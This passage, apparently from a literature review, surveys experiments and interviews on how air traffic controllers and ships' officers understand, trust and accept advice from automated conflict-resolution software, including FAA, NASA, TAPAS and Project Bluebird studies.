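A second TAPAS trial involved planners who balance traffic demand against capacity a day ahead. They had much more time and much fuller explanations, including decision trees for individual flights. They found the explanations appropriate but said much of the detail belonged in training and certification. Planners already rely on a European program that assigns delays without showing its reasoning, and they trust it because it works. They would rather see the effect of a solution, such as how many flights it would delay, than how the algorithm produced it.

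Controllers in the conflict trial similarly wanted to know which flights were involved, how much time was left, how close the aircraft would pass, what the best solution was and when the flight could return to its route. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025), people supervised drones near an airport under time pressure and found the CPA between drones and crewed aircraft the most useful information. They turned to the algorithm's inner workings mainly when it failed to find a route. Cocchioni and colleagues likewise suggest that the target separation may be all the explanation a controller needs in urgent situations.

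### What navigators gain from seeing more

Unlike MAHALO, experiments with ships have measured *situation awareness*. The usual definition has three levels: noticing what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In one common measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers stop a simulation and ask participants questions about it, so the answers can be marked right or wrong.

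Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, used this technique with nautical students and licensed navigators in a ship simulator. The researchers added layers of labels, diagrams and simulated movements to show what an autonomous ship's collision avoidance software was doing and why. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. However, the layers didn't improve all three levels of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decisions.

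van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, gave 34 navigators sixteen traffic situations at two levels of complexity, with four amounts of information about the software's reasoning. According to the thesis that includes this experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the amount of information affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The thesis treats this as support for showing supervisors more.

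The broader literature is also moderately favourable to transparency. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 experiments, many from military and industrial settings. In the nine that measured situation awareness, greater transparency either improved it or made no difference.

The contrast with air traffic control may come from what people know before the explanation appears. MAHALO's controllers averaged nearly two decades of experience and could work out the two-aircraft conflict for themselves. Someone supervising an autonomous ship has to find out what it has detected and what it is going to do, and so may need information about the software that would be redundant for a controller.

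A supervisor may know why the software chose a manoeuvre and still not want it. Jose and colleagues showed four experienced deck officers recorded encounters in which the researchers' software compared its proposed manoeuvre with two alternatives. The officers could pause and replay each recording before deciding.

| Encounter | Officers who accepted the proposal |
|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 of 4 |
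| One ship, crossing | 4 of 4 |
| Two ships, both head-on | 1 of 4 |
| Two ships, one to give way to and one that should give way | 3 of 4 |

In the third encounter, three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to contact the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that would depart from the collision regulations. The software could not allow for such a conversation, so its comparisons left out this option. The fourth officer accepted the proposal and said the comparison had helped.

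The officers rated the comparisons as useful for understanding the software. They were less sure that the comparisons contained enough information for a decision, and their answers suggested that the extra reading added to their workload. One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the trajectory was clear enough. Jose and colleagues warn that novelty may have raised the ratings. They also had no group without explanations, so nobody knows whether the officers would have made the same sixteen decisions without them.

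### Does explanation change understanding, acceptance or the decision?

Explanations can improve understanding, and the effect is clearer when researchers test what people know. Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 people with no background in the subject up to six levels of detail about how a program finds a path. With more detail, they answered questions about the algorithm more accurately and confidently. But when the algorithm did something unexpected and the added detail didn't explain it, participants could end up more confused than before. An advisory to make an unfamiliar manoeuvre is likely to create that situation, so a partial explanation may be worse than none.

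A Delft experiment on rerouting en-route traffic, *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, also measured actual and perceived understanding. Both rose when the display showed more of the constraints behind the algorithm's choices. The study had only ten participants, but it suggests that MAHALO might have found a benefit if it had tested controllers' understanding with questions.

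The effect on acceptance depends on what the explanation reveals. In MAHALO, it seems to have made some controllers more willing to accept the advice and others less willing, leaving the average almost unchanged. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered a wider range of tasks. In it, greater transparency led people to depend more on automation and made their joint performance faster and more accurate. Many of those tasks probably gave people less room for a legitimate preference of their own than a choice between a turn and a slow-down.

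Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments come closest to testing whether an explanation leads to better decisions, because some of the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simplified ship on a screen. In 32 of 40 trials they had to turn to avoid another ship. An aid called Caskade recommended turning left or right, and the students had eight seconds to choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees. Four of the 32 recommendations were wrong. The students knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it failed.

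In an earlier study, participants followed a similar aid 71 percent of the time, although it was right 87 percent of the time. They were reluctant to turn left, which the collision regulations discourage, and followed only 63 percent of the recommendations to do so, compared with 89 percent of those to turn right. Miss distances were much smaller when they ignored the aid.

For the new experiment, Pharmer and colleagues added the collision regulations to the aid's calculation and told participants about it in advance. Participants followed the advice more often and avoided the other ship more safely than in the earlier study. The researchers attribute the improvement to the clearer instructions.

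But the advice had also changed. The new aid gives each turn three penalties between 0 and 1, for miss distance, lost efficiency and breaking the regulations, and recommends the turn with the lower total. For example, a right turn might score 0.8 for miss distance and 0.3 for efficiency, and a left turn 0.2 and 0.3. An aid that counted only those two factors would recommend the left turn, because its total is 0.5 and the right turn's is 1.1. If the left turn also gets the full penalty of 1 for breaking the regulations, its total rises to 1.5, and the new aid recommends the right turn, which most participants would have chosen anyway.

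Some of the improvement could therefore have come from more familiar advice. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to run the new algorithm both with and without the explanation.

Their second experiment did make a direct comparison, by showing only half the participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation. The confidence estimates brought no benefit. Participants also followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more mistakes and they trusted it less. Pharmer and colleagues had expected people to rely on it more for these problems. A confidence estimate can show that a recommendation may be wrong, but it gives the person no way to work out whether it is.

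## Simulations of tools close to operational use

In most of the experiments so far, controllers saw a few prepared conflicts and had to respond to the advice. At work, they run a whole sector and can leave an advisory unread. Since the early 1990s, American researchers have tested several tools in more realistic conditions, with certified controllers, heavy traffic and people flying the simulated aircraft.

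### Acceptable advice that controllers seldom used

The earliest of these tools, Conflict Resolution Advisory, added suggested solutions to the FAA's short-term conflict alert. When the alert went off, a text list showed a single solution, such as a 30-degree right turn for one of the aircraft. Aircraft keep flying while the controller reads, so the designers needed to know how much time to allow. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) measured this with six controllers from the Fort Worth centre. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) then tested a revised version with eight controllers.

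In the first week of the prototype study, three controllers could use the advisories or ignore them. In the second week, the other three had to read each advisory aloud and say whether it would work, though they didn't have to carry it out. The controllers in the later study had the same task.

| | Prototype, week 1 | Prototype, week 2 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the advisory | Optional | Had to judge it | Had to judge it |
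| Conflict alerts | About 300 | 358 | 1,411 |
| Advisories judged | – | 125 | 258 |
| Judged acceptable | – | 72% | 75% |
| Mean time to respond | 18.4 seconds (advisories used) | 12.7 seconds (acceptable ones) | 17.7 seconds (acceptable ones) |

When use was optional, controllers issued the advised manoeuvre only 16 times. Many alerts came with no usable advice, because no action was necessary or the software had no solution. If usable advice was as common as in the second week, controllers received about 105 usable advisories and followed roughly 15 percent of them. Since the second group found 72 percent acceptable, much of the unused advice was probably good enough.

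The controllers in the first week usually resolved the conflict themselves and looked at the advisory afterwards if they had time. This supports the explanation that checking takes too long. They also had to look away from the two aircraft to read the list. The controllers said they occasionally followed an advisory just to see what it would do, so some of the 16 uses weren't endorsements.

After the later study, six of the eight controllers said they wouldn't use the tool as presented because it wasn't reliable enough. Another said they would never use it because they didn't want to look away from a conflict, and the last said they would use it occasionally as a back-up. The tool had suggested a manoeuvre for only 43 percent of alerts. When controllers judged a manoeuvre unacceptable, it was mostly because they thought the turn was too small or would cause a conflict with another aircraft.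 The objection about causing a conflict concerns safety, but the objection to small turns could also come from a preference for wider margins.

The measured times also limited what the software could suggest, because allowing more time for a response rules out more manoeuvres. With pilots' responses included, the prototype study suggested allowing up to 40 seconds between an advisory and the start of the manoeuvre. The later study, with heavier traffic, suggested 49 seconds, in which an aircraft at 480 knots flies 6.5 miles. Between the two studies, the designers raised the allowance from 24 to 40 seconds, and the share of alerts for which controllers reported that the software had no solution rose from 11 to 28 percent. Part of the increase came from extra aircraft flying under visual rules, for which the software often had no solution. But controllers who keep finding the list empty have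 less reason to look at it promptly, which slows their responses further.

### From a single answer to a ranked menu

The research organisation MITRE had meanwhile developed Problem Analysis, Resolution and Ranking (PARR), a program that generated several solutions to a conflict and ranked them. According to *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013), PARR became part of the prototype of the conflict detection tool URET in 1998, but the FAA then installed URET in all 20 of its en-route centres without PARR. Controllers could use URET to test a solution of their own against the predicted traffic, and try another if it failed. The paper doesn't give the FAA's reason for leaving PARR out, so the omission isn't evidence that controllers had rejected it.

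MITRE later built a new tool, Conflict Resolution Advisories, on PARR, and Hah and colleagues evaluated it for the FAA. Each sector had a radar controller, who deals with immediate conflicts and talks to pilots, and a radar associate, who plans ahead and coordinates with other sectors. The researchers compared having the tool at both positions, at the associate's position only, and at neither.

The simulation used Kansas City airspace, and the twelve participants were certified controllers from other centres. They worked two high-altitude sectors in 50-minute runs. During each run, traffic rose from about a third to 150 percent of the sector's *monitor alert parameter*, a value the FAA sets to limit how many aircraft a sector handles at once.

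Clicking on an aircraft's altitude, heading or speed opened a menu. Even without the tool, colours in the menu showed which values were free of conflict, so the experiment tested what recommendations added to that information. The tool added suggested solutions, some in two steps, such as a turn now and a return to the route a few minutes later. Another menu ranked solutions for both aircraft together. In one example, the top suggestion was to turn one aircraft five degrees and send it back towards its route after two minutes. The remaining suggestions were, in order, a descent for either aircraft, a speed increase for one, a speed reduction for the other and a 15-degree turn.

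### Ranked first, but at the wrong altitude

In the airspace that Hah and colleagues simulated, eastbound flights normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and westbound flights at even thousands. The tool did not apply this rule when it ranked solutions, so its top suggestion was sometimes an altitude that was wrong for the direction of flight. Controllers disregarded these suggestions and looked for another altitude.

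Suppose aircraft A from the earlier example is flying east at 35,000 feet. Climbing 1,000 feet would resolve the conflict with B, but it would put A at an altitude for westbound traffic. A controller who follows the rule would have to move A by 2,000 feet, turn it, or agree an exception with the next sector.

Hah and colleagues timed one case in which the controller disliked the suggested altitude. The controller opened the menu of ranked solutions, opened the list of other altitudes after 13.5 seconds, selected 40,000 feet at 20.9 seconds and sent the instruction at 32.1 seconds. The researchers estimate that a correct suggestion would have saved about 20 seconds. That is probably too high, because the controller would still have needed some of that time to send a correct suggestion. Hah and colleagues don't report how often the tool suggested a wrong altitude, so the total time lost is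 unknown, but controllers mentioned the problem in both the questionnaires and the interviews.

The suggested altitudes weren't necessarily unsafe, since the software checked each proposed change for conflicts over the next 12 minutes, but an altitude could pass that check and still break the rule. Controllers value the rule because it keeps opposing traffic apart, so they can leave an aircraft alone for several minutes without it losing separation. They call this *positive control*. An aircraft at the wrong altitude needs more attention, including from the next controller who handles it.

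Hah and colleagues call the suggestions a design fault. But the tool's designers at MITRE had seen the direction-of-flight rule as a restriction that better software might relax. Their earlier plans listed less frequent use of the rule as a possible benefit of the tool, because more aircraft could then fly at their preferred altitudes. The evaluation didn't test this benefit. The controllers who took part saw the rule as part of keeping aircraft safe, and they worked traffic as they would at their own centres, where it applied.

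This is strong evidence that a rule or working practice can keep controllers from using an option. The menu already showed which altitudes were free of conflict, so a clearer explanation of the traffic wouldn't have changed the controllers' minds. Hah and colleagues suggest removing wrong altitudes from the menu, which a simple rule-based filter could do.

The controllers had a similar objection to turns that sent one aircraft ahead of crossing traffic, one of the "no-no's" that Kirwan and Flynn described. Hah and colleagues suggest this may be because controllers are worse at estimating how far along its route an aircraft will be than how far to the side. The software's predictions have the same weakness. When one aircraft turns to cross ahead of another, a small error in the timing of either can use up the margin between them. This objection would be harder to deal with than the one about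 wrong altitudes, because a turn ahead is sometimes the better solution, and a filter that removed all such turns would remove those too.

### What the evaluation says about use

Controllers opened the altitude, heading and speed menus more often when the tool was available:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Radar controller: openings per run | 18 | 27 |
| Radar controller: time per opening | 3.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
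| Associate: openings per run | 21 | 33 |
| Associate: time per opening | 4.0 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in radar controllers' time per opening. Participants also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. At the radar position, one participant opened the menus 3 times per run without the tool and 39 times with it, while another opened them 35 times without it and 7 times with it.

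Hah and colleagues had not analysed which of the suggested solutions the controllers used, so their evaluation gives no acceptance rate to compare with those from the replay experiments. How often controllers opened the menus doesn't show how often they took the advice, because radar controllers opened them mostly when no conflict warning was showing for the aircraft and may have been looking for a free altitude for a routine climb.

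The controllers liked the idea of the tool better than the menus. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the suggested solutions at 1.83 on average, the altitude menu at 2.00 and the speed menu at 0.08. Seven of the twelve wanted the tool at both positions, three only at the associate's, one only at the radar controller's, and one saw no need for it.

The controllers mainly complained that the menus held too much information and took too many clicks. Some found the tool less useful when they were busy. Hah and colleagues propose showing only the best solution at first, with the option of exploring others. The Spanish controllers who tested TAPAS asked for the same thing. However, if the top-ranked altitude is wrong, the controller again has to search for another, so showing one solution requires a better ranking.

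All the participants said they needed more training, and in the interviews they asked for at least a week. They had one day of preparation for this experiment, after a week in a related one. They were also working in unfamiliar airspace, and even the version without the tool had data link and other features that their usual equipment lacked. Some wore eye trackers or caps that recorded brain activity. Their dislike of the menus could therefore partly reflect inexperience, but more practice wouldn't correct altitudes that were wrong for the direction of flight.

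Average workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the three arrangements, but they fell over the three test days, and more steeply with the tool. Hah and colleagues expect that a longer experiment would have shown lower workload with the tool than without it. They are extrapolating from three days, though, and the controllers may just have been catching up after a harder start.

The tool's benefit is clearer in how early controllers acted. The researchers identified 26 pairs of aircraft that would lose separation if nobody intervened to keep them apart, and compared what happened to them:

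| | No tool | Associate only | Both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that triggered an alert | 81% | 72% | 70% |
| Pairs predicted to pass within 6 miles in under 6 minutes | 62% | 24% | 23% |
| Time left before the predicted loss of separation at the last instruction | 6.4 minutes | 9.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

The last row covers only the 22 pairs that needed action whatever else the controllers did. Each improvement over working without the tool was statistically significant. Short-term conflict alerts, which warn of more immediate danger, also became less frequent, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.108). The tool did not significantly change how far or how long aircraft flew in the sectors.

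Controllers thus resolved conflicts earlier with the tool, even though they often criticised its suggestions. They may have accepted the good suggestions, or used the menus to find their own solutions sooner. These possibilities lead to different designs, because in the second case the tool would be useful mainly as a display of constraints.

### Solutions on request

A NASA simulation in August 2012 came closer to answering that question, because the researchers tracked what controllers did with each solution. Five controllers, all current or recently retired front-line managers, worked five high-altitude sectors around Cleveland through four stages of increasing automation. At the third stage, traffic was about 50 percent heavier than normal. Half the aircraft could receive route changes by data link, and the controllers had to instruct the rest by voice.

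Homola, Morey and colleagues analysed this stage in *Analysis of Interactive Conflict Resolution Tool Usage in a Mixed Equipage Environment*. The software detected conflicts automatically but proposed a solution only when a controller asked for one. The controller could click on a particular part of the display to indicate which aircraft to move and whether the software should look first for a turn or a change of altitude. The software then drew a trial route or altitude change, which the controller could send, modify or cancel.

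Controllers asked for a solution in 22 percent of the 1,073 conflicts displayed to them. They opened a menu that showed which altitudes were free in 14 percent, including a few conflicts where they also asked for a solution. They handled about two-thirds of the conflicts without either tool, though some may have needed no action. Use varied from 6 percent of conflicts in one sector to 34 percent in another.

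Of the 258 solutions that the researchers analysed, controllers accepted 118 (46 percent) and rejected 140 (54 percent). These figures don't show how many they modified before sending. The rejection rate depended on how much work a solution would involve:

| | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Aircraft with data link | 47% |
| Aircraft without data link | 74% |
| Controller's own aircraft | 51% |
| Another controller's aircraft | 75% |
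| Conflict predicted inside the controller's sector | 45% |
| Conflict predicted outside it | 67% |

For an aircraft without data link, the controller had to read out the instruction and then enter the new route into the computer. Controllers also had to coordinate with a colleague before moving that colleague's aircraft. So a solution could be safe and easy to understand but take more effort than it was worth, particularly if the next sector's controller could resolve the conflict later. This fits the explanation that controllers give different weight to a solution's drawbacks than the software does.

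Homola and colleagues reviewed recordings of all 140 rejections. After rejecting a suggestion, controllers most often tried to move the other aircraft. The next most common responses were to use a different type of manoeuvre, such as an altitude change instead of a turn, and to leave the conflict until another controller took over the aircraft. Some controllers kept the type of manoeuvre but changed its details, for example by turning left instead of right.

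A rejection here is weaker evidence of distrust than it was in the replay experiments, because a controller who asks for one solution, cancels it and asks for another is comparing options. The controllers rated their confidence in the solutions at 5.5 out of 7 on average, and two of the five ranked this tool first among those available, so distrust can't explain most of the rejections. Homola and colleagues didn't classify the solutions by familiarity, so the results don't show whether controllers rejected unfamiliar ones more often.

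### When the software acts unless someone stops it

At the fourth stage, traffic was twice today's level and every aircraft had data link. The software now sent solutions directly to aircraft, provided the solutions stayed within limits such as 90 seconds of delay or a 60-degree turn. It waited until eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. Controllers could see some conflicts two minutes earlier and use that time to act first or to block automatic instructions to particular aircraft.

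In *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen*, Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues (2013) counted 288 solutions that the software sent without a controller's involvement, just over half of all data-link instructions for aircraft in conflict. Controllers blocked automatic instructions 100 times, with each aircraft counted separately. Aircraft lost separation only twice in six 40-minute runs, both times because of errors in running the simulation.

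Under this veto rule, the 288 solutions don't count as acts of agreement. The blocks are more informative because a controller had to act to impose them.

The controller of sector 38 blocked the software most often and wrote, "I do not always trust the solution." Solutions in that sector had also been rejected unusually often at the third stage. The controller of sector 49 let the software send a high proportion of solutions and reported that the tools reduced workload. Personal trust probably contributed to the difference, but sector 38 was also narrow and constrained by local traffic, while aircraft spent the longest in sector 49 and fewer of them were climbing or descending. Because each controller worked only one sector, the researchers couldn't separate the controller's effect from the sector's.

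Three controllers, including the one in sector 49, objected more specifically to the separate program that took over when a conflict was less than three minutes from a loss of separation, because it could only turn aircraft. Two of the three said it was better to stop a climbing aircraft at a lower altitude, and one said they had to step in before the software turned it. Even a controller who generally trusted the automation was therefore ready to override these turns. Letting the program change altitudes would address the complaint more directly than trying to raise controllers' trust.

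### Habits change when the work changes

Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at Automation Behavior During a Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, compared how conflicts were resolved at all four stages:

| Stage | Traffic compared with today | Software's part in resolving conflicts | Altitude changes | Turns and route changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Warned of conflicts | 83% | 10% |
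| 2 | 20% more | Also tested controllers' own solutions | 82% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% more | Also proposed solutions on request | 61% | 32% |
| 4 | 100% more | Also sent solutions itself | 19% | 75% |

Part of the shift towards route changes at the fourth stage came from the software, which rarely changed altitudes. But the controllers' own instructions shifted too, and by then most of them were also route changes. Mercer and colleagues suggest that data link was a large part of the reason. A new route takes a long time to read out by radio but is easy to send electronically, so controllers had less reason to prefer altitude changes.

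If that is right, an option can be unfamiliar because it is laborious, and controllers may adopt it once it becomes easier to carry out. An on-screen explanation would not have the same effect. But the comparison can't prove this, because traffic, data link and automation all increased together. Mercer and colleagues also suggest that, in very heavy traffic, controllers may have avoided altitude changes to follow the rule that sets altitudes by direction of flight, which the FAA's tool ignored.

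The software and controllers still chose different solutions at the fourth stage. When at least one of the two aircraft was in level flight, controllers used altitude changes for about a quarter or more of their solutions, while the software used turns wherever it could. Mercer and colleagues warn that this mismatch could disrupt cooperation between controllers and the software. They recommend adding more of the controllers' methods to the software, such as starting an aircraft's descent early or pausing a climb until other traffic has passed.

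### Learning the ranking from controllers

The European project JARVIS is trying to learn such preferences from controllers' decisions. In March 2025, the French civil aviation university ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space began testing the project's assistant in Toulouse with en-route controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. ENAC's first announcement (2025) describes three versions: conflict detection alone, detection with advice from a program trained on controllers' real decisions, and detection with advice based on expert judgement. Each controller took part for three days, while software simulated the pilots and neighbouring sectors.

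Later that month, a second announcement from ENAC (2025) described the set-up somewhat differently. An Airbus program called TESLA detects conflicts and calculates solutions, and a second program, CORA, ranks those solutions by what controllers prefer. CORA shares its name with the earlier European advisory tool. In this description, the three versions are TESLA alone, TESLA with a ranking based on expert judgement, and TESLA with a ranking learned from controllers.

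The difference between the two descriptions affects what the results can show. If controllers in the first version see solutions without CORA's ranking, the comparison measures what the ranking adds. If they see only conflict warnings, it also measures the effect of receiving any advice at all. Either way, comparing the learned ranking with the experts' ranking would test whether data from past decisions captures something experts fail to write down.

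A ranking learned from controllers' past decisions could avoid the FAA tool's mistake without anyone programming the altitude rule, since those decisions would mostly follow the rule. Like other software that copies controllers, it could also rank last the useful options they rarely choose, such as a speed change, and acceptance rates alone wouldn't reveal that.

The FAA and NASA results are published, but ENAC's two announcements about the JARVIS trials mainly describe their design. The second also mentions early insights into usability, reliability and trust, but gives no figures. ENAC planned another session for May 2025 and promised results by the end of that year.

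## What controllers and ships' officers say when they watch and question the software

A record of past decisions, like the one the French trials use to rank solutions, shows what controllers chose but seldom why. To learn why, researchers interview controllers and ships' officers, sit beside them at work, or ask them to comment aloud while a program handles traffic. The answers can reveal considerations the software's designers didn't know about, and the vocabulary that would make an explanation understandable. But the groups are small and nobody has to act on the advice, so the answers can't establish how often people would refuse a suggestion in real operations. They also don't settle whether a refusal was right, because that depends on what would have happened if the person had agreed.

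People also describe their own habits imperfectly. When the Swedish participants described how they solved a conflict, they left out a solution they had often used.

### Thinking aloud about Hawk and Falcon

In a Project Bluebird study, Procter and colleagues asked controllers to watch the rule-based program Hawk and the optimising program Falcon run a simulated sector, and to comment on what they saw. As described earlier, the displays showed relevant aircraft and recent clearances for both programs, but planned paths only for Falcon. The controllers received no advisories to accept or reject. The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of controllers.

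Hawk's marking of relevant aircraft helped controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk marked a flight called TomJet because a faster aircraft was following it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes. At that rate, two aircraft 10 miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. Without the marking, they would have had to guess this from its instructions.

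In another case, Hawk had been giving headings to a flight called AKK8 and had not put it back on its own navigation, which would have let the crew resume their planned route. The controllers couldn't see why, and called it "over controlling". The display was little help, because it lists clearances and has no entry for an instruction that Hawk hasn't issued. A plan might have shown when AKK8 was due to return to its route, but Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance.

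Falcon gives controllers a complete plan for every flight. They saw the benefit of this but found it "a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises several aircraft together, so a bend in one aircraft's path may make sense only when seen with the paths of two or three others. A controller who wants to check a single turn then has to read most of the plan. Procter and colleagues conclude that more complex programs need displays better suited to them. However, their comparison can't show how much of the difficulty came from the display, because Falcon also controls traffic differently from Hawk.

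Understanding the programs often lowered the controllers' opinion of them. The controllers frequently judged that the programs fell short of good controlling, and one said their opinion worsened each time a program failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe program if it doesn't control traffic to professional standards.

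This is evidence against relying on explanation alone to raise acceptance. It also suggests that two of the five explanations are connected, because the controllers' distrust grew out of specific breaches of working practice. Changing the label on the software would do little to reduce that distrust. The breaches may also have been more than matters of style. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate formal assessment in which instructors rated both programs unsatisfactory on safety, even though no aircraft had lost separation.

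### How controllers judge their colleagues and their tools

The controllers judged Hawk and Falcon by the standards of their daily work. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched controllers in two British operations rooms, sat in on simulator training, and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers. The controllers put safety first, followed by *orderliness*, which means giving as few instructions as possible, and *expeditiousness*, which means getting aircraft through the sector quickly.

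The complaint about AKK8 concerns orderliness. An aircraft on an assigned heading needs at least one more instruction, and the controller has to remember to give it. A program that minimises distance while keeping aircraft apart can do well on safety and expeditiousness and still create this extra work.

Controllers also judge one another by whether they keep agreements. Before a flight crosses into the next sector, the two controllers agree on the level and heading at which it will arrive, and they regard failing to deliver it that way as bad controlling. An advisory that changes the flight's level near the boundary could therefore make a colleague think less of the controller who follows it, even if it keeps every aircraft apart.

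Controllers work in *watches*, groups that share the same shifts, and get to know one another's styles. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers working with an experienced colleague they know well leave more unsaid and take more shortcuts, which can save time and fuel. With a newly qualified colleague, or one they know less well, they may work more formally and make their intentions clearer. They still trust that colleague to a degree, because they trust the colleague's training and licensing.

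A controller can therefore accept a manoeuvre from one colleague but consider it too risky from another, depending on whether the controller can predict what that colleague will do next. The replay experiments couldn't detect this, because each participant worked alone and saw every advisory under the same label or one of two labels. Controllers would have less reason to trust a new program than a newly qualified colleague, because the program has worked no shifts with the watch and holds no licence. But Procter and Rouncefield studied trust in colleagues and existing tools, so applying their findings to advisories is an extrapolation.

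Controllers learn the weaknesses of their existing tools by using them. One told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the conflicts a tool flagged for a planned climb were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at picking out the real ones. Another said that about 90 percent of a tool's output was right, and knew from experience when to be careful with the rest. The two may have been talking about different tools, and both figures are impressions. Procter and Rouncefield use the term *trust contours* for the boundaries controllers learn between situations where a tool is reliable and situations where it isn't.

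Controllers share this knowledge within a watch, and watches differ in how they use the same equipment. If all the volunteers in a study come from one watch, their acceptance rate may partly reflect that watch's habits.

Procter and Rouncefield argue that software doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, as long as controllers can recognise when to be wary of it. This works well for warnings, because a controller who ignores a false one sees the two aircraft pass safely and learns something about the tool. After rejecting an advisory, though, the controller sees only how their own solution turned out. Learning when to trust advisories would therefore probably take longer, unless controllers could replay the traffic afterwards using the rejected manoeuvre.

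Some controllers can imagine accepting advice they wouldn't have thought of. In Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), a Bluebird researcher quotes one who was interested in having software as a support controller if it could "demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Another said that software can consider a flight's whole trajectory, and that a small change of speed or heading can make a big difference to it.

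That second comment is hard to address on a display for an advisory like the slow-down. The controller who slows the aircraft has to monitor it, but the benefit may appear several sectors later. A solution space diagram or a marking of relevant aircraft covers only nearby traffic, so it would show the monitoring work but not the benefit.

### When the shortest path is a poor one

Controllers also know things about their airspace and its users that path calculations leave out. Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, looked for cases where a mathematically optimal solution would work poorly in practice. They interviewed one controller with over 20 years' experience at the Southern California approach control centre, in three meetings in February 2014, one of them beside live traffic. They say they weren't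 trying to reach general conclusions, so the interviews are useful for the individual cases they describe.

One concerns the order in which aircraft land. Every aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, called *wake turbulence*, and a light aircraft has to stay further behind a heavy one than the other way round. Under the standards that Surakitbanharn and colleagues reproduce, a light aircraft must follow a heavy one by 6 miles, but a heavy one can follow a light one by 3. Two heavy aircraft need 4 miles between them, and two light ones need 3. The order of four arrivals therefore changes how much space they take up:

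| Landing order | Required gaps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, light, heavy, light | 6 + 3 + 6 miles | 15 miles |
| Light, light, heavy, heavy | 3 + 3 + 4 miles | 10 miles |

The second landing order saves 5 miles, or two minutes at 150 knots, which is enough to fit in another aircraft. The controller preferred such orders when arrivals were congested. A program that finds each aircraft the shortest safe path and lands them in order of arrival would miss the saving.

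The problem here is what the program optimises. Wake categories are published, so a designer could easily add them to the calculation. It is harder to decide how to weigh the saving against fairness, since in the second order the aircraft that arrived first lands third.

Other cases depended on knowledge that no standard contains:

- **Cargo flights.** The controller preferred to land two cargo aircraft, one heavy and one light, as close together as possible. Surakitbanharn and colleagues suggest that this saved waiting time for the workers and trucks on the ground. A program that minimised each flight's delay separately would have no reason to do it.
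- **Fast airlines.** The controller knew that one airline's crews tended to keep their speed up on the way in, and controllers allow for this when they space arrivals. An advisory that relies on such a crew slowing down promptly is less safe than it looks on the screen.
- **Military airspace.** At Gillespie Field near San Diego, departures to the northwest climb straight towards aircraft arriving on one of the satellite-guided approaches. A turn to the west would take them clear once they were high enough, but the airspace there is under military control, so using it takes extra coordination. Departures instead wait on the ground for about 20 minutes.

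The westward turn at Gillespie resembles the wrong altitudes that the FAA's tool suggested. The turn would look clear on a display that showed only traffic, but a controller who knew the area would hesitate to use it. A program could store the boundary of the military airspace, but it would also need data on how long permission takes and how often it is granted.

These cases support the explanation that unfamiliar options break rules or working practices, and they show how varied those practices are. They are weaker evidence about refusals, because Surakitbanharn and colleagues didn't show the controller any advisories. Most also concern arrivals, where a controller arranges a whole queue. Separating two aircraft in cruise may involve fewer such considerations.

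Fennedy and colleagues asked more directly about refusal. They had eight controllers, six of them qualified for approach control, imagine a busy sector in which the software proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another, while the controllers believed that a single turn would be enough. More would have rejected the advisory than accepted it. Some trusted their own skill more, some thought the solution inferior, and some objected to the length of the radio message. Two instructions take up more time on a busy frequency than one, even if the resulting paths are shorter.

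Controllers' answers about an imagined case may overstate how often they would refuse. In the Shannon replay experiment, controllers accepted more than half of the solutions that came from a colleague. However, they only had to press a key and didn't have to read a long instruction to a pilot.

The controllers also described explanations they would find usable. One suggested a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant traffic or display a line of text. Another wanted only keywords naming the two aircraft and their headings. Either explanation would answer a question about the traffic but wouldn't show why two instructions were better than one.

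The number of controllers who request an explanation is a poor guide to its priority. All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor, the highest totals for any of the 11 purposes. Yet when the controllers ranked the purposes by importance, they put these two last and making sure that an advisory was safe first. With only eight people, the differences in ranking weren't statistically significant.

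### Seamanship and the other ship's intentions

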